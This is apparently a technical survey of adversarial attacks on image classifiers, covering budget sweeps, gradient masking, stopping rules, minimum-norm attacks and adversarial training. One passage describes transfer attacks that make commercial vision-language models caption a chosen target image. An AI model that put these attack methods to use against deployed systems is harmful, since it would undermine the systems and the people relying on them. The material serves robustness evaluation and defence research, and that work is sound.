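| Budget | Where the step ends | Classifier's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
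| 0.2 | Before the band | Cat | Failure |
| 0.4 | Inside the band | Dog | Success |
| 0.6 | Beyond the band | Cat | Failure |

A perfect attack with a budget of 0.6 would succeed, because it could stop at 0.4. The one-step attack fails because it always moves the full 0.6. Testing a few shorter steps in the same direction would find the error.

The thin band can also mislead an attacker who estimates minimum distances by binary search over the budget, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends for fixed-budget attacks. Binary search is reliable only if an attack that fails at one budget also fails at every smaller one. In a search from 0 to 1.2, the one-step attack fails at 0.6, so the search moves up to 0.9 and never tests 0.4. It finds no adversarial example, although one exists at a distance of 0.3.

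*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports a similar pattern in a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255. The network classified 71.0% of unaltered test images correctly. FGSM raised its accuracy to 77.0% at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255, so the larger budget made the attack weaker. PGD with 25 steps reduced accuracy to 0% at both budgets.

Gomes also measured the loss along the gradient direction in networks of this kind. The loss rose sharply close to the image and then fell rapidly, so a full FGSM step went past the points where it was highest. The networks had probably learned to recognise images one full step away without becoming robust to shorter steps.

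This problem affects iterative attacks less, but their steps often grow with the budget. If each step is a tenth of the budget ε, a budget of 4/255 gives steps of 0.4/255, while a budget of 20/255 gives steps of 2/255, which can jump over a band 1/255 wide.

A fixed step size avoids this but can keep the attack from using the whole budget. Ten steps of 1/255 from the original image cannot change any pixel value by more than 10/255. An attack with these settings returns the same result at budgets of 16/255 and 32/255, so its success curve is flat between them for any classifier.

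An attack should use more steps when the allowed distortion is larger. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the number needed is usually proportional to the allowed distortion and inversely proportional to the step size. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but one case needed a million. An evaluator can check whether an attack has enough steps by doubling the number and seeing whether success rises. The evaluator should repeat this check at each distortion limit, because enough steps at 4/255 may be too few at 32/255.

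With other nested limits, too, a weak search can succeed more often under the tighter limit, as happened in a few of the ℓ1 experiments by Shirian and colleagues.

### Gradient masking

Extra budget is of little use to an attacker whose gradients point the wrong way. Gradient masking is the name for a defence that has adversarial examples but no useful gradients for finding them. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes:

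- The defence includes an operation without a usable derivative, such as rounding the pixel values.
- The defence changes the input at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next.
- The defence feeds the output of one computation into another many times, which makes the gradients vanish or explode.

For the first cause, the attacker can replace the operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, while still using the real operation to compute the classifier's output. If the operation removes noise and returns almost the same image, the approximation can be the identity function. For random defences, the attacker averages the gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). For the third cause, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of new variables whose gradients behave normally.

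Gomes compared a network that used ordinary PGD training with two published defences, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation. The entries are accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | No attack | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 66.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |

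The PGD-trained network behaves as the theory predicts. Its accuracy falls steeply as the budget grows, and the stronger AutoAttack finds few additional errors. With Adversarial Interpolation, doubling the budget raises PGD's success rate by only 3.5 percentage points, and even an attack with no distortion limit leaves some images correctly classified. With Feature Scatter, PGD's success rate rises with the budget and reaches 100% without a limit, yet at 8/255 PGD misses many of the errors that AutoAttack finds, so the tests can't prove that an attack is adequate.

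Some of these figures can be corrected without another experiment, because any perturbation allowed at a smaller limit is also allowed at a larger one. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Adversarial Interpolation to 39.0% at 8/255, so its robust accuracy at 16/255 cannot exceed 39.0%. PGD overestimated robust accuracy at 16/255 by at least 31 percentage points.

### Carrying a solution over to a larger budget

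An attacker can prevent success from falling by starting each larger budget from the solution at the smaller one:

1. Run the attack at the smallest budget and save the best perturbation for each image. A perturbation that causes an error always ranks above one that doesn't.
2. At the next budget, start one run from the saved perturbation and others from the original image or from random points.
3. Save the best of the new and old perturbations, and continue to the next budget.

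Every saved perturbation remains within the larger limit, so an image on which the attack has already succeeded still counts as a success. In the thin-band example, the attack finds an error at a limit of 0.4 and keeps it at 0.6, even if every new search at 0.6 ends beyond the band. The attack still needs fresh starts, because short steps from a saved perturbation at a local peak of the loss may never reach a better perturbation.

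Results from a run with a large budget can also be useful at smaller budgets. If a run with a budget of 16/255 returns an adversarial example whose largest change is 7/255, that example also counts as a success at 8/255. To draw the best available robustness curve, the evaluator should sort all the adversarial examples by the distortion they actually use, whatever budget produced them.

Combining the runs in this way hides one of the warning signs, because the success rate can't fall as the budget grows, even if the search is poor. An evaluator should look at the separate runs for each budget before combining them.

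### Three sweeps over the budget

Three recent studies raised an ℓ∞ budget in stages and obtained very different results. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial vision-language models in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* covers medical images. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) tested a defence for ImageNet classifiers.

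| Study | What the attacker could see | What counted as success | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Other, open models | The model describes a chosen image | 4.0% at 4/255 | 80.0% at 32/255 |
| *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, transfer between convolutional networks | Another network | Any wrong label | 75.5% at 2/255 | 79.0% at 32/255 |
| Guesmi and Shafique | The classifier but not the defence | Any wrong label | 23.9% at 2/255 | 41.4% at 20/255 |

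Yuan and colleagues altered photographs so that a model would describe a chosen target image instead. They computed the perturbations on three open image encoders, then submitted the altered photographs to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model captioned both the altered photograph and the target image, and another language model scored the similarity of the two captions. A score above 0.5 counted as a success. Over 100 pairs of images, the average success rate rose with the distortion limit, from 4.0% at 4/255 to 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255.

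Several features of this experiment favour a steep rise. The photograph and the target were unrelated, so success would have been close to zero without a perturbation. The attacker also had to produce a particular description on a model with unknown internals, which is harder than causing any error on a known classifier. The default attack takes 300 steps of 1/255, so weak search probably did not limit the larger budgets much. But the gain at 32/255 came with a large loss of image quality. Yuan and colleagues describe that budget as far above the usual range for imperceptible changes, and it guarantees a PSNR of only 18 dB.

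Guesmi and Shafique tested DRIFT, a defence that puts four small filters in front of a classifier and uses one, chosen at random, for each input. They trained the filters so that the gradients through different filters would point in different directions and a perturbation made for one filter would be less likely to work on another. With a ViT-B/16 classifier, accuracy was 80.5% without an attack. PGD perturbations computed on the bare classifier lowered accuracy to 76.1% at 2/255, 74.7% at 4/255, 68.3% at 8/255, 63.0% at 16/255 and 58.6% at 20/255, which is five times the customary ImageNet budget.

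This was in effect a transfer attack from the undefended classifier to the defended one. Guesmi and Shafique call the results an upper bound on robustness. They also ran PGD through the filters, averaging the gradient over 5, 10 or 20 random draws at each step.

| Budget | Accuracy, attack unaware of the filters | Accuracy, aware, 5 draws | Accuracy, aware, 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | not reported | 82.0% | 76.1% |
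| 2/255 | 76.1% | 74.6% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 74.7% | 57.6% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 68.3% | 37.5% | 18.5% |

Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points under the unaware attack and by 42 under the aware attack with 20 draws. Better gradients also helped more at larger budgets. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by 6 points at 1/255 and by 19 points at both 4/255 and 8/255. With 20 draws, the aware attack was almost as effective at 2/255 as the unaware attack was at 20/255.

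Every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 20/255, so the defence's true robust accuracy can be no higher at 20/255 than at 8/255. The aware attack reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 18.5%, so the 58.6% is mostly due to what the attacker didn't know. Small differences between these figures mean little, since one accuracy under attack (82.0%) is higher than the accuracy without an attack. The experiments may have used different samples of images, and the random choice of filter adds some variation.

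### Whether success and distortion are decoupled

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* concludes more generally from its flat curves that success is independent of both the size of a perturbation and its effect on image quality. The study tested seven attacks on four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, using four medical image datasets and five budgets.

| Networks | Setting | Range of success rates across the five budgets |
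|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | White-box | 93.1% to 94.1% |
| Convolutional | Transfer | 75.5% to 79.0% |
| Transformers | White-box | 99.5% to 100% |
| Transformers | Transfer | 91.4% to 92.8% |

Saturation explains part of this. The white-box attacks on transformers had at most half a percentage point left to gain at any budget, so their curve had to be flat. Saturation can't explain the transfer results for convolutional networks, which had more than 20 points left to gain and rose by only 3.5 points.

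A more likely explanation is that the classifiers were already wrong before the attack. The networks had been trained on everyday photographs from ImageNet, and the researchers did not retrain them for the medical classes. They counted any image misclassified after the perturbation as a success, and did not report how many images the networks had misclassified beforehand. A classifier that guesses at random would be wrong about 86% of the time with the seven skin-lesion classes, 89% with the nine tissue classes and 80% with the five retinal classes. If the networks were anywhere near this level, most of the images counted as successes would have been misclassified without any perturbation.

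The comparison between attacks fits this explanation. Six of the seven methods, from one-step FGSM to elaborate iterative attacks, had average transfer rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. It would be odd for such different attacks to transfer equally well unless about four-fifths of the images were misclassified from the start and the attacks added little. The seventh method reached 92.3%, but it combined gradients from every network in a family that included the target, so this was not really a transfer result.

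In this study, image quality fell as the budget rose, so the attacks were using the additional distortion, even though they didn't cause many more errors. Early stopping would also flatten the curve, but the images would then look much the same at 8/255 and 32/255, because an attack that stops at its first error leaves the rest of a larger budget unused.

Weak search is harder to rule out, because the iterative attacks took ten steps at every budget, which may be too few at 32/255. But in the white-box setting they succeeded on at least 97.7% of images on average, so a better search could improve that rate only slightly. In the transfer setting, a better search on the source network would not necessarily help on the target.

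Across all 3,500 combinations of dataset, budget, attack, source and target, the study also reports a correlation of 0.03 between success rate and ℓ2 size. Pooling can hide a real effect when the classifiers differ greatly. Suppose a larger budget raises success from 50% to 60% on one classifier and from 90% to 100% on another. The pooled correlation is only 0.24, even though the budget helps both equally. Within single datasets, the strongest correlation between success rate and SSIM was −0.125, but each dataset still mixes networks and attacks, so the same problem remains.

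PSNR and ℓ2 size, by contrast, had a rank correlation of −1. For images of the same size, this follows from the formula for PSNR, though the study presents it as a finding about how closely the two measures are related.

The study shows that attacks with similar success rates can produce images of very different quality, which is a good reason to report both. It doesn't establish that distortion has no effect on success. To test for an effect, the researchers would need to retrain the networks, attack only images the networks classify correctly, and include budgets below 2/255, where most of the errors may appear.

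### When the true class changes

In a robustness curve, an answer counts as wrong if it differs from the original label. This makes sense only while the image still shows the same thing. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 allows an attack to turn any image solid grey, and a solid grey image has no correct label.

Attacks with a distortion limit well below 0.5 can already change the label that a person would give an image. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) examined this on CIFAR-10 in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. At 8/255 the change is imperceptible and the label stays the same. At 16/255 some attacked images look partly like another class while others look unchanged, and at 32/255 the human label changes in many cases. In their examples, low-contrast images changed class at smaller limits than high-contrast ones.

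Perturbations made against an ordinary network usually don't change how a person would label the image, even when they are visible. Those made against an adversarially trained network are more likely to add features of another class, so at 16/255 a frog may begin to look like a deer. Errors are therefore most likely to be reasonable answers when a robust classifier is attacked with a large budget.

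Addepalli and colleagues use Tramèr and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of adversarial example. A sensitivity-based example changes the classifier's answer but not a person's, while an invariance-based example changes a person's answer but not the classifier's. A standard robustness curve records only changes in the classifier's answer. If an image of a frog has come to look like a deer at a distortion of 12/255, then at a budget of 16/255 the curve counts "deer" as an error and "frog" as correct.

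Adversarial training has the same difficulty, because it teaches the network to give every image within the budget its original label. In tests by Addepalli and colleagues, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered the accuracy of standard PGD training on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 81.1% to 64.9%. With TRADES, another method of adversarial training, raising the budget even reduced robustness at 16/255, where accuracy under a strong gradient attack fell from 19.3% to 10.1%.

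Their method trains the network on two kinds of large perturbation. For the first, the attack includes an LPIPS penalty that keeps the image perceptually close to the original, and the network learns to give the original answer. For the second, which may have changed the image's true class, the network learns a mixture of its answers to the original image and to a strongly perturbed version.

The budget at which labels begin to change depends on the dataset. Addepalli and colleagues put the limit of imperceptible change at 4/255 for SVHN, which contains photos of house numbers. This is half their limit for CIFAR-10. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, people can often still read an MNIST digit after noise of 0.3, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

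Addepalli and colleagues measured robustness at 16/255 mainly with RayS and the Square Attack, which changes square patches at random. Neither attack uses gradients, and both tend to produce images that people still label as before. The largest of their CIFAR-10 networks classified 35.3% of images correctly under these two attacks and 26.6% under AutoAttack. Part of that difference comes from AutoAttack's stronger search, and part may come from images that people would now label differently. To separate the two causes, people would have to label the attacked images.

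## Rules for stopping an attack

A budget limits how far an attack may move an image, and a stopping rule determines how much of that distance it uses. Two attacks with the same gradients and the same budget can return very different images if one stops at its first success and the other continues. The stopping rule also largely determines whether a larger budget changes the result.

### Five rules applied to one image

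Most attacks use one of these rules or a combination of them:

- First misclassification: the attack checks the label after every step and ends when it changes.
- Fixed number of steps: the attack takes every step, whether or not the label has changed, and projection keeps it within the budget. PGD normally works this way.
- Distortion limit: the attack doesn't project, and ends when it reaches the largest distortion allowed.
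- No further progress: the attack ends when the quantity it is optimising stops improving.
- Search for the smallest distortion: the attack continues after its first success and looks for an error closer to the original, until it runs out of steps or can't improve the answer noticeably.

Suppose an attack moves an image in a straight line in steps of 0.1, with a budget of 0.8. After it has moved a distance t, the confidence margin is

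> margin = 4(t − 0.25)

The margin starts at −1 and reaches zero at t = 0.25, the minimum distance in this direction. The rules give these results:

| Rule | Steps | Distance returned | Margin | Distance returned with a budget of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First misclassification | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fixed number of steps (20) | 20 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Distortion limit | 8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
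| No further progress | 9 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Search for the smallest distortion | 3, then 5 halvings | 0.253 | 0.01 | 0.253 |

The search in the last row takes three ordinary steps and then bisects the interval between 0.2, where the label is still correct, and 0.3, where it is wrong.

In the table, doubling the budget changes the results only for attacks that use the full budget. Their margin rises from 2.2 to 5.4, but their success rate stays the same because every attack had already succeeded with the smaller budget. An attack that stops at its first error benefits from a larger budget only on images where it would fail with the smaller one.

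The step size matters too. With steps of 0.2, stopping at the first misclassification returns 0.4 instead of 0.3.

The example has only one direction, so it doesn't show one difference between projecting and stopping at the limit. On a real image, an attack that projects can keep moving along the edge of the allowed set and find a higher loss there, while an attack that stops at the edge cannot.

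### Combined rules and false stops

JSMA, an early ℓ0 attack that Carlini and Wagner describe, combines two of the rules. It changes the most influential pixels a pair at a time until the image receives the target label or the number of changed pixels exceeds a limit. Carlini and Wagner's own ℓ0 attack starts with every pixel available, repeatedly rules out the one that matters least, and stops when the remaining pixels are no longer enough to cause the error. In their targeted tests on MNIST, JSMA changed 56 pixels on average and their attack changed 16.

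A targeted attack may also need a rule for stopping when the image enters a class that is neither the original nor the target. In *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) use adversarial examples to teach a small network where a larger network's decision boundary lies. Their search ends when the image crosses into the target class, when a third class gets the highest score, or after a maximum number of steps. They keep only the images that cross into the target class.

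A rule that stops an attack when it makes no progress can end the attack almost as soon as it starts. Carlini and Wagner found this with defensive distillation, a defence that makes a network's logits about a hundred times larger. The softmax then gives a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero. The optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues had used therefore makes no progress and terminates. The same optimiser works with a loss based on logits.

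Taking a fixed number of steps does not solve this problem, because the steps can be useless. Croce and Hein attacked a defended CIFAR-10 network with PGD at 8/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 90.2%. After they divided all its logits by a million, which leaves every predicted label unchanged, PGD reduced the accuracy to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with longer steps. A lack of progress is therefore weak evidence that no adversarial example exists.

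### DeepFool: stop after crossing

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, applies the formula for the distance to a flat boundary again and again:

1. The attack estimates the distance to each wrong class's boundary and chooses the nearest.
2. It moves by (gap / ‖w‖₂²) · w, where the gap is the true class's logit minus that class's logit, and w is the gradient that closes the gap fastest. This would land exactly on the boundary if the scores were linear.
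3. If the label has not changed, it repeats the calculation from the new point.

In the straight-line example, the first move lands exactly on the boundary at 0.25. If the gap is instead curved and equals 1 − 4t + 2t², it closes at t = 0.2929, and the successive estimates are 0.2500, 0.2917 and 0.2929. Each falls slightly short, so the image gets closer to the boundary without crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore enlarge the final perturbation by 2%. Enlarging the second estimate by this amount gives 0.2975, which takes the image across the boundary.

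Heo and colleagues needed a similar push across the decision boundary because their steps shrink as the gap closes. If each step removes 40% of the remaining gap, the gap falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216 but never reaches zero. They therefore add a small constant to the gap when computing the step length, which makes the image cross.

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the ℓ2 norm of its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison favours DeepFool because FGSM used one ε for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them, and most images needed a smaller one. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool and the older penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues produced perturbations of nearly the same size, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and the penalty method took more than 50.

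DeepFool is fast because it stops the first time it crosses the decision boundary, without checking for a closer crossing. This matters more on adversarially trained networks. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) compares DeepFool with its own attack, DDN, on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. The average ℓ2 size of successful perturbations was 4.96 for DeepFool and 1.84 for DDN. Within an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the network's robust accuracy appeared to be 93.1% under DeepFool and 69.9% under DDN.

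Software versions of DeepFool add stopping rules for difficult images. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists a maximum number of iterations and a criterion that guards against vanishing updates.

### Carlini and Wagner: search over a weight

In the straight-line example, the objective of Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack is the squared distance plus the penalty for not yet causing an error, weighted by c:

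> t² + c · max(1 − 4t, 0)

If the weight c is below 0.125, the lowest point of this objective is at t = 2c, short of the boundary. For example, a weight of 0.1 leaves the image at t = 0.2, where it is still correctly classified. If c is above 0.125, the lowest point is at the boundary. A large weight would do no harm if the attacker could solve the problem exactly, but gradient descent moves in steps of finite length, and a large weight makes some of them too long.

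The best weight c varies greatly between images. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, the best values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. The attack therefore runs the binary search over c in an outer loop and the Adam optimiser in an inner loop, with c held fixed.

In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and took 10,000 steps for each, or 200,000 steps per image. Most of these steps were unnecessary, since Adam came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

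An early-abort rule saves some of this work by ending the inner loop and moving on to the next c when the objective stops falling. According to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a library of attacks, the original code offered such a rule as an option. The library's version also abandons the outer loop if c exceeds a maximum. Rony and colleagues used early stopping with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each. The attack used 54,007 of a possible 90,000 gradient computations on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet.

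Penalising the ℓ∞ norm directly works badly because the norm depends only on the largest change, so a gradient step reduces that change and lets the next largest grow past it. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise all changes above a threshold τ. Each time the attack gets every change below τ, they lower τ by 10% and continue from the current solution. They stop the search the first time any change is not below τ when the attack finishes.

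### Oscillation and the best image

The optimiser in Carlini and Wagner's attack repeatedly crosses the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues explain that the penalty for an unsuccessful attack vanishes once the attack succeeds, leaving only the distortion term, which pulls the image back towards the original. When the image returns to the correct class, the penalty pushes it out again.

The straight-line example shows the effect with plain gradient descent, c = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1:

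| Step | Distance | Classifier's answer | Smallest successful distance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | Wrong | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.320 | Wrong | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.256 | Wrong | 0.256 |
| 4 | 0.205 | Correct | 0.256 |
| 5 | 0.564 | Wrong | 0.256 |

An attack that returns its last image does well if it stops after three steps, fails after four, and more than doubles the distortion after five. An attack that returns its best image gives a distortion of 0.256 in all three cases, because more steps can't worsen the best result. The choice also affects measured robustness. With a limit of 0.4 and five steps, an attack that returned its last image would count as a failure even though it had found three errors within the limit.

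Keeping the best image takes very little extra computation. The attacker already has to run each image through the network to compute a gradient, and that run also gives the network's label. Only the final image needs an extra check.

Which image an attack should keep depends on its goal. A minimum-distortion attack should keep the misclassified image closest to the original. A fixed-budget attack should keep a misclassified image if it has found one, perhaps the one with the largest margin. Basic PGD returns its last image, which can be correctly classified even if an earlier one was misclassified.

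Keeping the best image protects the result but doesn't make the search efficient. In the example, the distance keeps cycling between about 0.24 and 0.59, and no step after the third improves on 0.256. A smaller c or a shrinking step size would reduce the swings, and much of the later work on minimum-distortion attacks consists of ways to do this automatically.

### DDN: shrink after success, enlarge after failure

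DDN stands for "decoupled direction and norm". It has no penalty weight. Instead, the attack keeps the perturbation at a set radius, uses the gradient only to choose its direction, and adjusts the radius according to the label:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, scale it to a chosen length, and add it to the perturbation.
2. If the current image is misclassified, multiply the radius by 0.95. If it isn't, multiply the radius by 1.05.
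3. Rescale the perturbation to exactly the new radius, clip the image to valid pixel values, and round it to whole grey levels.

The attack runs for a fixed number of steps, then returns the misclassified image with the smallest perturbation. Rony and colleagues start with a radius of 1 and shorten the gradient steps from 1 to 0.01 during the search. They adjust the radius by 5% at each step, so that 100 successes in a row would reduce the radius to about 0.006, roughly the smallest change an image file can store.

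DDN also oscillates. Near a boundary at 0.25, a successful radius of 0.262 leads to 0.249, which fails, and then to 0.261. Each pair of steps reduces the radius by only 0.25%, because 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. At that rate, closing the gap from 0.262 to 0.25 takes nearly 40 steps, and half of them fall short of the boundary.

DDN still took far less computation than Carlini and Wagner's search over c. On 1,000 ImageNet images that an Inception-v3 network classified correctly, DDN took 100 steps and under 10 minutes, and its perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 0.38. Carlini and Wagner's attack took over 35 hours and averaged 0.47. On MNIST, their attack had a slightly smaller average than DDN, 1.40 against 1.46, but it needed 540 times as many gradients.

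### Boundary projection: reach the boundary, then follow it

Boundary projection, the attack Zhang and colleagues tested in the rounding experiments described earlier, is designed to stay on the misclassified side of the decision boundary. It takes a fixed number of steps in two stages. The first stage follows the gradient until the label changes, with steps that start short and grow longer. On ImageNet, this stage took about 3 steps when the total was 20 and about 8 when it was 100.

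The second stage reduces the distortion by moving at right angles to the gradient of the loss. To a first approximation, this leaves the loss unchanged, so the image remains misclassified. Suppose that a flat boundary lies 0.25 in front of the original image, and that the attack has crossed it at a point 0.3 forward and 0.4 to the side. The perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 0.5. If the next target is 0.45, the attack keeps the 0.3 and reduces the sideways part to

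> √(0.45² − 0.3²) ≈ 0.34

It can continue until the sideways part is gone, leaving a perturbation of 0.3. The remaining excess of 0.05 comes from how far past the boundary the attack landed, so starting with short steps helps. DDN would shrink both parts together, cross back into the correct class at a size of about 0.42, and then need another gradient step to leave it.

Real boundaries are curved, so a sideways move can still end in the correct class. If it does, the attack steps back out along the gradient. All these adjustments get smaller towards the end of the search.

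On ImageNet, boundary projection with 20 steps produced perturbations with an average ℓ2 size of 0.35 after rounding. DDN averaged 1.18 with 20 steps and 0.43 with 100. DDN did better on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps, where it succeeded on every image with an average of 0.21, while boundary projection succeeded on 97% with an average of 0.30.

The published algorithm for boundary projection returns its last image, and the step back out of the correct class is not guaranteed to succeed. The attack can therefore lose an adversarial example it had already found. This might explain some of its failures on CIFAR-10, where increasing the number of steps from 20 to 100 did not raise the success rate. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

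### FAB and FMN

FAB, an attack by Croce and Hein, uses the same linear estimates as DeepFool but keeps searching after it first finds a misclassified image. Each time it finds one, it saves the image if it is the closest to the original so far, then moves 10% of the way back to the original. Each step also mixes in the point on the estimated boundary nearest to the original, with a weight of at most 0.1, to keep the path from drifting sideways.

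In the straight-line example, FAB first overshoots the boundary by 5% and reaches 0.2625. It moves back to 0.236, then crosses the boundary again to reach 0.2513. After its last step, FAB takes the best image and uses the scores to estimate where the line back to the original crosses the boundary. It repeats this estimate three times. In the example, the first estimate already gives 0.25.

FAB also restarts from random points, each half as far from the original input as the best adversarial example so far. Croce and Hein ran FAB and PGD with 100 restarts each on CIFAR-10. Measuring robust accuracy at five ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budgets took about 12,100 seconds with FAB and 31,900 with PGD, partly because PGD needed a separate run for each budget.

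Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, combined DeepFool's distance estimate with DDN's changing radius. Their attack, FMN, adjusts its own budget at each step:

- Before the first success, the attack sets the budget to the current distortion plus the estimated distance to the boundary. In the straight-line example, this gives 0.25 immediately.
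- After a success, it saves the perturbation if it is the smallest so far and reduces the budget by a fraction γ. The new budget is never larger than the best distortion found.
- If it has succeeded before but the current image is correctly classified, it raises the budget by the fraction γ.

The attack then takes one gradient step within the new budget. The fraction γ falls almost to zero by the end, which damps the oscillation that continues in DDN, where the fraction stays at 5%.

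FMN also projects the perturbation only when it exceeds the budget, whereas DDN always rescales it to the exact radius. Constant rescaling hinders the search for sparse perturbations, so avoiding it makes FMN usable in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ as well as ℓ2. Against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with several settings tried on each image, FMN's median ℓ1 distance was 3.04 and FAB's was 4.79. FMN's median ℓ2 distance was 0.61, slightly below DDN's 0.64. FMN usually came within 10% of its final distortion in fewer than 100 queries.

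### What the searches cost, and what is in use in 2026

The ℓ2 attacks have comparable results on ImageNet from two studies of Inception-v3 networks. The studies used different samples of images, so only figures in the same column can be compared directly.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Average ℓ2 size, Rony and colleagues | Average ℓ2 size, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (2015) | 41 | 0.38 | – |
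| Carlini and Wagner (2016) | 21,309 | 0.47 | – |
| DDN (2018) | 100 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Boundary projection (2019) | 20 | – | 0.35 |

DeepFool's count exceeds its number of iterations because each iteration needs a gradient for every class it considers. DeepFool looks very competitive here, but the classifier had ordinary training, and the attack failed on 1.5% of the images.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, although no single attack has replaced all of these methods. FAB became one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Carlini and Wagner's method and FMN are both still used. Shirian and colleagues used FMN in their 2026 experiments on capped ℓ1 perturbations. Grindstaff, Lindberg and Schkoda used a version of Carlini and Wagner's method on small networks in *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025). Their version checks every 10 steps whether the objective has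 fallen.

Newer work tends to tune the parts of existing attacks rather than invent new ways to reach the decision boundary. In *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) chose FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule separately for each classifier. They compared combinations of these settings on nine robust networks, using 100 CIFAR-10 images and ℓ∞ perturbations.

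At a budget of 8/255, average robust accuracy was 64% to 68% with the logit-based loss and 83% to 96% with cross-entropy. AutoAttack gave 64%. The loss mattered more than the schedule. The best combination used a schedule that shortens the steps when progress stalls instead of ending the search. Like FMN, the tuned attack returns the best perturbation from the whole run.

### Stopping the attack early in adversarial training

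Adversarial training runs an attack at every training step, so the stopping rule also determines which examples the network learns from. The standard method runs PGD for a fixed number of steps, which pushes each image as far into the wrong class as the distortion budget allows.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found early evidence that training on overly large perturbations can make a network less robust. They trained existing networks for five more passes through the data, using only attacked images. DeepFool's examples increased the average distance to the decision boundary by about 50% on MNIST networks and 40% on one CIFAR-10 network. FGSM's larger perturbations sometimes reduced that distance, and they raised the CIFAR-10 network's error on ordinary images from 11.5% to 21.2%. When the researchers doubled or tripled the size of DeepFool's perturbations, the benefit shrank. Some of the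 enlarged perturbations visibly turned one digit into another, so the network was learning wrong labels. The researchers also measured the distances with DeepFool, which probably made all the networks look more robust than they were.

DDN made it practical to train on near-minimal examples from a stronger search. Rony and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 89.0% of unaltered images correctly and 67.6% under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% and 56.1%, but they had trained it against ℓ∞ attacks, so the comparison is weak evidence about the stopping rule. Pintor and colleagues later attacked the DDN-trained network with FMN and reduced its robust accuracy only to 65.5%.

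Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed a simpler change to PGD. Their method, friendly adversarial training, stops the attack τ steps after the first misclassification. In the straight-line example, the training image is at 0.3 for τ = 0, 0.4 for τ = 1 and 0.6 for τ = 3. If τ equals the maximum number of steps, the method is ordinary PGD training. If PGD never fools the network, the method uses the final image, as in ordinary PGD training.

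The argument for weaker examples is that full-strength PGD can move images of one class into the region occupied by ordinary images of another. The network then has to give different labels to very similar inputs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues looked for this overlap in a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. In one of its later layers, ordinary images of the two classes produced separate groups of activations. The groups mixed heavily with 20-step PGD, but much less when PGD stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image.

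The milder loss still gives a provable upper bound on the error rate under attack. That rate counts each misclassified image once, however confident the error is, so training can limit it without using the most confident error. The bound is tighter than the one behind TRADES, which uses the highest loss in every case.

The method makes training examples harder as the network improves. Early in training, one or two steps may fool the network, and the attack stops there. Later the attack needs more steps, so the examples move further from the originals. Stopping early also saves computation, because the attack rarely uses its maximum number of steps at the start of training.

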